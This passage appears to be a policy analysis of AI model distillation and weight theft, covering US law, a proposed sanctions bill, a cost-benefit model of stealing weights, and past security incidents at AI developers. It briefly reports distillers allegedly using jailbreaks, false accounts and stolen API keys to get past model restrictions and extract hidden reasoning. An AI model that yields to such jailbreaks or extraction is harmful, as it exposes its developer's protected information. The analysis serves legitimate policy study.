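Open-weight models provide another route. Martindale cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could run it without an account at any closed-model developer. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained K2, an earlier model in the series, on answers from GPT-4o. If they are right, Inkling may have learned indirectly from an OpenAI model, even though Thinking Machines did nothing covert.

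The models that NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model with open weights, so account checks could not prevent anyone from distilling it.

Once an open-weight model has a capability, restrictions on who may use closed models do little to stop it from spreading. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's index, so for many skills the restrictions may be effective for less than a year. They should work for longer on skills that the open-weight model learned badly from a closed one. For instance, a model trained on Kimi K3's answers is unlikely to learn the browser exploits that K3 couldn't manage.

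### What the restrictions cost

The extra checks fall heavily on students, security researchers and new companies, the groups for which Anthropic tightened verification. Distillers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If a model developer blocks a stolen key before warning its owner, the owner's software stops working too.

Most people in China who want Claude are not involved in distillation. CNAS says resellers sell to developers, researchers and others who can't buy American models directly, and that the leading Claude reseller on China's online marketplaces had made over 50,000 transactions. The regional ban therefore helps sustain the reseller networks that distillers hide in. It also sends honest users to intermediaries that may save and sell their conversations. Lifting the ban would weaken that market, but Chinese developers could then buy Claude's answers openly, and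 Anthropic's other security reasons for the ban would remain.

Smaller developers elsewhere could also lose out. Fedasiuk argues that making only models that nobody could distill would artificially protect two or three American companies at the expense of everyone else who wants to build on their advances.

A company could go further and close its API, offering its best model only through its own applications. Lambert says in Interconnects that some companies may do this, but that no leading developer will risk giving up its API soon, because it is a fundamental part of what they sell. He expects people to train on the best models for as long as APIs offer them, and thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible.

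Closing the API might not stop distillers, since some allegedly share premium subscriptions. Lambert noted in February that Anthropic hadn't said whether the distillation campaigns used its API, its chat application or Claude Code. As he predicted, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept their APIs open.

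## The legal treatment of distillation and of weight theft

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights risks prison under American law. Someone who distills the model has usually broken a contract, and may also have committed a crime, depending on how they got its outputs.

### Copying the weights

Weights fit the legal definition of a trade secret well. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a trade secret must not be generally known, it must be valuable because others don't know it, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to protect it. A weights file on a few guarded servers meets all three. The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner sue. Breaking into the developer's computers to get the file would also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the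 main federal law against hacking.

Prosecutors have applied these laws to AI in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Economic espionage is the more serious charge because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with up to 10 years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft.

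Prosecutors said Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's AI processors and networking hardware, and Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) says he used them to support two start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department called the case the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China.

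The Ding case did not concern model weights. It might be easier to prove that a weights file is a trade secret than to prove the same of thousands of pages of documents, because the file is a single item with an obvious value. But the authorities could arrest Ding because he worked in the United States, and they would have much more trouble reaching a hacker who copied weights from abroad.

### Copyright, patents and contracts

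Sokhansanj finds that most branches of American law give a developer little help against distillation. Copyright can protect a model's program code, but a distiller never sees the code. The model's answers usually have no copyright, because an AI system can't legally be an author. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) had reached a similar conclusion about copying a model through its API. Copyright protects code but not its function, and a copy can do the same job with different code.

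Patents also give developers little protection against distillation. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method of building or running the model, and Sokhansanj says the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

Distillation often breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can close the account and sue, but to sue it has to identify the actual customer and show what the breach cost. If a reseller opened the account under a false name, the company that trained on the answers may never have agreed to the terms. Sokhansanj also objects to calling every such breach theft, because the word would then have no clear limit.

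### Whether mass distillation takes trade secrets

Sokhansanj considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, so they are hard to call secret. Trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying it. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), which discusses software, says the law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive. Reverse engineering becomes a trade-secret problem only if it involves breaking some other law.

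The developers' best argument is that mass distillation goes beyond ordinary study of a product. The companies Anthropic accuses allegedly used thousands of accounts under false identities, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Coordinated accounts also let a distiller learn far more about a model than a normal customer could. Some distillers allegedly used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions and can reveal information the developer meant to hide.

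*Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* gives this argument some support. The defendants had allegedly scraped so many life-insurance quotes from the web that they acquired enough of Compulife's database to threaten its business. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed, even though the quotes were online. Sokhansanj replies that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, neither of which is at issue in distillation. The database seems the more important difference, because it can be assembled from enough quotes, while a model's weights can't be assembled from any number of answers. An AI developer would therefore have to identify some other secret that the distiller had taken.

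Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate for trade-secret protection. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, records of tool use or token probabilities. Since he wrote, some evidence has emerged that hidden reasoning leaks. A developer that could prove a distiller had extracted it would have a much stronger claim than one that could prove only bulk collection of ordinary answers. The developer would still have to show that its precautions were reasonable, which could be difficult if the right prompt was enough to reveal the reasoning.

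### Why evading a ban is riskier than breaking the terms

The CFAA punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), many courts once read the law so broadly that breaking a website's terms of service could violate it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to search the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on a closed model's outputs has probably not violated the CFAA, despite breaching the provider's terms of service.

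A ban ends the customer's permission to use the service, so a distiller that returns under a false name is getting past a barrier, whereas Van Buren misused access he already had. Sokhansanj thinks such evasion could bring civil and even criminal liability. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

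The comparison with *Cuomo* isn't exact, because the records in that case were confidential, while a distiller gets the kind of answers any customer can buy. Distilling with a stolen API key is closer to *Cuomo* than distilling through an account opened under an invented name.

The table applies this analysis to five ways of learning from or copying a rival's model.

| What the rival does | Best claim against it | Likely strength |
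|---|---|---|
| Trains on answers bought under its own name | Breach of contract | Good, but not a crime |
| Returns under false names after a ban | CFAA | Plausible |
| Uses stolen API keys | CFAA | Strong |
| Extracts hidden reasoning traces | Trade-secret theft | Plausible, if the developer can prove it |
| Copies the weights | Trade-secret theft, and often the CFAA | Strong |

### The White House memorandum and the House bill

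Kratsios's April memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, promised government help but created no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate and developing best practices. The memorandum also promised to "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government needs to add specific accountability mechanisms. A later presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence officials to help willing companies protect their models from adversaries who try to steal or replicate them, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

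The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow sanctions for distillation itself. As introduced, it covers unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model, but only if the distiller gets round access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the pattern of its requests, including whether they fit another model's development schedule.

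The State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign distillers and the resellers that supply them with accounts, and would then publish the distillers' names. The president could freeze the distillers' and resellers' U.S. assets and prohibit dealings with them. A committee of government agencies would also vote on adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The bill seems to require this vote only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 might not trigger it.

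A Just Security article supports letting the president decide whether to impose the asset freezes, because he could then offer not to impose them if a company stopped distilling. It also predicts that the assessment will show how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation, which isn't clear from the public record.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backed the bill as part of a package of measures against China. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

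As of early December, the bill had apparently not become law. Some supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists only three China measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the final version, all about chips or chipmaking equipment. The new Congress convenes on 3 January, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If H.R. 8283 hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

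Other members of Congress have proposed less punitive bills. One would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, October 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another would make it easier for AI companies to share information about attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

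### Threats of sanctions and China's reply

The government can put companies on the Entity List without H.R. 8283. NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Bessent said both the list and financial sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. Moonshot, the main target of the accusations that month, said Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

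Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025 for reasons other than distillation. If Anthropic's account of Zhipu's 2026 campaign is right, being on the list didn't stop the company from distilling Claude.

A report by the House Select Committee on China also recommended sending distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution and treating extraction as industrial espionage, according to an April article in The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The second proposal would give distillation much the same legal status as weight theft. Sokhansanj's analysis suggests distillation doesn't have that status now.

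China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in July if the United States harmed Chinese interests. On 9 September, the day after the American agencies' advisory, it promised "resolute countermeasures" against any action to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Neither statement named a specific measure. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so effective retaliation would probably have to target other American companies.

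The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies have distilled Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also reports the ministry's complaint that some American AI companies abuse their market power by putting unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements. A Chinese court that shared this view would be unlikely to enforce those agreements against a distiller.

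### Weak enforcement and broad definitions

American law is hard to enforce against people in China. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) says prosecutors would struggle to pursue foreign suspects under the CFAA, and developers would struggle to prove that their model's outputs gave a rival model its capabilities. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop distillation, though they may be useful as punishment or in foreign policy.

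Rules broad enough to catch every distiller could also catch ordinary researchers. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports new legislation but says H.R. 8283 defines extraction too broadly because the definition relies heavily on terms of service. The version introduced in April allows sanctions against any foreign person who carries out an "attack", not just people connected to China or Russia. A student in Paris who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's consumer terms, could technically be sanctioned. The sanctions don't apply to American companies, so they would not cover xAI's admitted distillation of OpenAI's models. The committee's amendments may have narrowed the definition.

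Stronger rights over outputs could also hold back open models. Sokhansanj cites Lambert's point that distillation helps train smaller models, many of them open. He argues that frontier developers learned from public writing, open-source software and published research, and shouldn't get broad new rights to stop others from learning from their models. Just Security acknowledges that sanctions could also cause problems for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

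### What this means for a rival's choice

For an American or European company, distillation carries much less legal risk than stealing weights. A company that trains on answers bought under its own name risks losing its account and perhaps being sued. If it steals weights, its staff could go to prison and a court could order it to stop using the model.

The difference in legal risk between distillation and weight theft is smaller for a Chinese company, because its staff in China are unlikely to face an American court for either one. But anyone the company recruits inside an American developer to steal weights could still face the charges that Ding faced. A company that distills can leave the riskiest step, opening false accounts, to resellers.

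American law already allows sanctions for trade-secret theft, so a company caught with stolen weights could lose access to American banks and technology. H.R. 8283 would expose distillers to similar penalties. That could deter some of them, but a company that expected sanctions for distilling anyway would have less legal reason to avoid stealing the weights.

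## Whether a rival that can distil still gains from stealing weights

A company that can distil a closed model will have a fairly good model without stealing anything. Theft makes sense for it only if the stolen model would be enough of an improvement to justify the risk:

$$\text{expected gain} = p\,(V_{\text{stolen}} - V_{\text{distilled}}) - C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the rival steals the complete file and gets the model working. $V_{\text{stolen}}$ is the value to the rival of the stolen model, including anything it builds with it, and $V_{\text{distilled}}$ is the value of its best distilled model over the same period. $C$ is the cost of the attempt, including expected losses from getting caught, which the rival incurs even if the attempt fails. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a similar comparison, in which each actor weighs the value of an AI capability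 against the cost of acquiring it.

Warnings about weight theft sometimes leave out $V_{\text{distilled}}$. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That might be true for a country with no leading developer of its own, but a company that trails by a few months has much less to gain. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to American AI companies that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead with one click. He would be roughly right on the day of the theft, since both countries would have the same best model, but the lead would reopen as soon as the American developer finished its next one.

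### A theft worth seven months

Suppose that a rival's best distilled model always trails the best public model by four months, which is Epoch's average for open-weight models, and that the target finishes each model three months before releasing it. Stealing the target's newest internal model would then move the rival ahead by seven months.

The improvement shrinks if the rival only runs the stolen model and doesn't develop it further. After three months the target releases the same model to the public. Four months after that, the rival would have distilled an equally good model anyway, so the stolen weights no longer give it any advantage.

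One way to measure the total benefit is in lead-months, where one lead-month means having a model that is one month better for one month. The improvement falls steadily from seven months to zero over seven months, so it averages 3.5 and adds up to 24.5 lead-months. If the distiller trails by $L$ months and the target finishes its models $R$ months before release, the total is:

$$\text{lead-months} = \frac{(L+R)^2}{2}$$

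| Distiller's lag | Model already on sale | Three months before release | Six months before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 12.5 | 32 |
| 4 months | 8 | 24.5 | 50 |
| 9 months | 40.5 | 72 | 112.5 |

The total depends on the square of the initial improvement, so small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on it. With a four-month lag, stealing a model already on sale brings only a third of the benefit of stealing one three months before release. A two-month delay in getting the stolen model running reduces the total from 24.5 lead-months to 12.5.

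The table includes a nine-month row because open-weight models trailed closed models by eight to ten months on private benchmarks. If public benchmarks overstate the ability of distilled models, a rival would gain more from stealing weights than one would estimate from its published scores.

The calculation also assumes that the distiller's lag stays the same. In April, Epoch AI described the gap between open and closed models as roughly constant, but a growing lag would make the stolen model useful for longer.

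A thief that can improve the stolen model also keeps its advantage for longer. If it progresses at half the frontier's pace, the seven-month improvement lasts 14 months and is worth 49 lead-months. If it matches the frontier's pace, the advantage never runs out. An internal model that speeds up AI research would therefore be an especially attractive target. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, gives the example of a model that makes its owner's research five times as fast, and suspects that an unreleased model without such an effect may not be worth stealing. The post is short, and Banerjee describes it as hastily written, but the arithmetic supports its emphasis on research speed. The thief would still need chips for its experiments, and Chinese developers are short of them.

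The following prices are invented to show how the chance of success affects whether theft is worthwhile. If each lead-month is worth $20 million to the rival, a successful theft in the main example is worth $490 million. The operation costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost the rival $100 million in sanctions and lost business, so $C$ is $60 million. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 12%. For a model already on sale, the benefit is $160 million and the required chance is 38%. A company that is happy to distil the public model might therefore still want to steal the next one.

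RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* points out that states can reuse their hacking tools and teams, so one more operation costs them far less than building the capability from nothing. They can also try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 65% chance of at least one success.

### What the file adds

The thief gets an exact copy of the model, including any skills the public service filters out, and can retrain it at will or query it without limit as a teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors with stolen weights also wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

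Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little from stolen weights about how to make the next model, apart from the stolen model's architecture. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, though, the thief might get it to repeat some of them. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that prompting would recover much. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

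### What limits its value

The model's size, several terabytes, makes it demanding to run as well as awkward to copy. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of a five-terabyte model takes at least 63 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $1.7 million a year, which a large company could easily afford, but serving millions of customers takes many more copies. A rival that distils can instead choose a student model small enough for its own chips.

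The cost of running a stolen model could matter more than the theft itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power used for training and instead use 100 times as much to produce answers. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay the much larger cost of producing answers. So far, developers have kept increasing the computing power used for training by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and what the model learns from it ends up in the weights. Running costs still matter, though, to a thief that wants to offer the stolen model widely.

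Weights also lose value as training gets cheaper. The same paper estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $45 million to reproduce seven months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that slower rate, the cost would be about $55 million, before counting cheaper hardware. These savings help only a rival that knows the newer methods, and training would still take months.

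Exposure is a larger risk for a company that sells the stolen model than for one that uses it only internally, although internal use earns no direct revenue. Banerjee suggests that developers could train a model to respond to a secret passphrase in a way that no other model would. The developer could then type the passphrase into a suspicious service to check whether it was running the developer's model.

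A discovered theft could bring criminal charges, sanctions and a diplomatic crisis. Developers would probably also tighten their security, so a thief might have just one chance and would want to save it for an especially valuable model. Banerjee raises this possibility but wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances, because security is hard.

### Whether distillation replaces theft

Distillation is cheap, and a rival can repeat it with every new public model. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman argue that Chinese companies went ahead with it because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value they got. IAPS, the institute where Bearman works, describes distillation as a way for adversaries to advance at lower marginal cost. Neither says that distillation makes theft unnecessary. Banerjee comes closest to drawing that inference,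 arguing that frontier weights have little extra value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, $V_{\text{distilled}}$ is already high and a rival gains less by stealing a public model. But this conclusion is stronger than the technical evidence supports, and Wildeford and Bearman themselves call the size of the effect unclear and disputed.

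Distillation's price advantage might not last. The blog DSHR (2026) argues that distillation works so well because AI companies heavily subsidise their services, and that it would be unaffordable if they charged enough to be very profitable. That seems exaggerated. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February would have cost at most about $10 million at ordinary prices, so prices would have to rise roughly tenfold before collecting that many cost as much as training a leading model.

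Distillation can therefore replace the theft of many public models, at least for a company that mainly wants coding or other skills that student models learn well. It can't replace the theft of an internal model, because there are no outputs to buy. A company that distils also needs its own research to overtake the frontier, while a thief could start from the frontier's newest model.

### Whether stolen weights make distillation better

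A company might also steal a model's weights and then distil from the stolen model, because having the weights would give it the full reasoning and token probabilities that an API withholds. This is also an inference, since none of the sources cited here makes that argument about theft directly.

A thief might distil the stolen model because a student could be smaller and cheaper to run, or have an architecture that suits Chinese chips. Selling the student is also less risky than selling the stolen model, since the developer may not be able to prove where the student's training text came from. But the student would lose some of the capability that made the theft worthwhile, and a poorly matched teacher can make a student worse.

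CNAS says China's government and developers have tried to overcome export controls by getting more chips, by industrial espionage and by distillation. This is consistent with theft and distillation supporting each other, but a company might instead pursue both simply because either one could fail.

If distillation and stolen weights do work well together, $V_{\text{stolen}}$ is higher for an experienced distiller than for other thieves. Such a company already has the prompts, software and staff to turn a teacher's outputs into a better student, but it lacks unrestricted access to the teacher.

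### Whether blocking distillation encourages theft

In the formula, anything that makes the distilled model worse makes theft more attractive. If new safeguards lengthen the distiller's lag from four months to six, the benefit of stealing an internal model rises from 24.5 to 40.5 lead-months. If the developer instead holds its models back for another three months, the benefit doubles to about 50. Lohn reasoned this way when he remarked that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, although he was describing one model and not predicting a general shift towards theft.

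How much theft this would cause depends on the rival's other options, such as the domestic data industry that China could build, according to Interconnected. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, likewise doubts that losing distillation would greatly hamper Chinese companies. He argues that American developers in effect distil human experts by paying them to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He says companies prefer to distil models, as Zyphra does, because it is much cheaper and easier than managing people.

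Neither suggests that these companies would turn to theft. If they are right and the lag grows by only half a month, the benefit of theft in the example rises by about 15%, from 24.5 to 28 lead-months, which is unlikely to change many decisions.

Companies that can distil a model may be unable to steal its weights. Collecting outputs takes money, engineers and a reseller, but getting several terabytes out of a guarded network may take an intelligence service. Sytsma says that measures that make a capability harder to acquire mainly affect actors who could have decided either way. By the same logic, better defences against distillation would push towards theft only those rivals that already had a realistic chance of succeeding. These might include a government that had not tried to steal weights because distillation was good enough.

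The displacement argument is therefore plausible but untested. It is strongest when a developer blocks distillation by keeping a model internal, because that raises the value of the weights more than filters or account bans do. A developer that does this should also protect the weights more heavily. Keeping the model internal may make that easier, since RAND noted in 2024 that models sold through an API have to stay online, which limits how well a company can isolate them. But staff still need access to an internal model, and at Anthropic they appear to use such models heavily.

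### How much attention each deserves

Toner told senators in April that focusing too narrowly on distillation could be counterproductive if it drew attention away from other threats. She also worried that some countermeasures would make American companies less competitive. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. In June, CNAS called distillation a strategic vulnerability that needed action before anyone could measure its effects precisely.

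The difference is partly about how safe the weights already are. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in protecting them. Toner cites RAND's conclusion that companies could improve their security immediately in many areas but would need significant long-term investment to resist more sophisticated attackers. RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts, and judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely to be feasible only for very capable attackers such as leading cyber powers. It listed distillation among the 38 because it was studying the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. That broad category made sense in 2024, but it obscures how much less a rival gets from distillation than from theft.

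That study is more than two years old, but later evidence fits Toner's view better than CNAS's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so spending on security is not good evidence that the weights are safe.

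Rivals are already distilling closed models' outputs at great scale, so defences against distillation are useful now. But a single successful theft of an internal model could do more harm than months of distillation, and the arithmetic suggests that a stolen model becomes more valuable to a rival as distillation gets harder. Moving money from weight security to distillation defences could therefore be a mistake even if those defences worked.

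### Attempts on developers' secrets

Spies and hackers have repeatedly obtained secrets from AI companies, but none of the cases in this table involved a confirmed theft of frontier weights. Most details of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases come from The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

| When | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Linwei Ding took confidential documents, mostly about AI hardware |
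| 2023 | OpenAI | An outsider took details about GPT-4 from internal messages |
| April 2026 | Mercor, a supplier of training data | Hackers took four terabytes of data |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts and reached internal code |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Federal agents arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room |
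| October 2026 | Anthropic | The start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details |

OpenAI says the 2023 intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, but employees say it kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub at the time. Toner says the intruder obtained proprietary information about how OpenAI develops its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the intrusion.

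Hacktron's researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break in and reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights, and it thanked the researchers for reporting the problem. The engineer arrested in October had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing. He faces charges but has not been convicted. Anthropic describes the data in the Cathedral case more mildly than Cathedral does, mentioning business contacts and basic account records.

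Thieves have already taken four terabytes of data from one company in the industry, Mercor. That is about the size Toner gives for a leading model's weights. The breach didn't involve a model, though, and developers presumably guard their weights more closely than Mercor guarded its data.

These cases also show that a rival with spies isn't limited to stealing weights or distilling. Toner says a valuable training secret may be a single sentence, which an employee can remember and take to another company. A rival that combined such secrets with distilled text might get close enough to the frontier that stealing the huge weights file was no longer worth the risk.

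The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's earlier count of one or two leaks referred to a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024. In autumn 2026, Alper wrote that there were few known cases of weight theft, but named none. Khanna had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for records of every known attempt to steal their weights, but none of the companies immediately responded to Alper's request for comment. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

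This silence is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. These attackers often go unnoticed for years, and a thief that used the weights only internally would leave little for outsiders to find. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to keep breaches quiet where the law allows.

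Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that a theft had already happened, and a 20% chance that any such theft would be public by now. If they had heard of no confirmed case, they should lower their 30% estimate only to about 26%.
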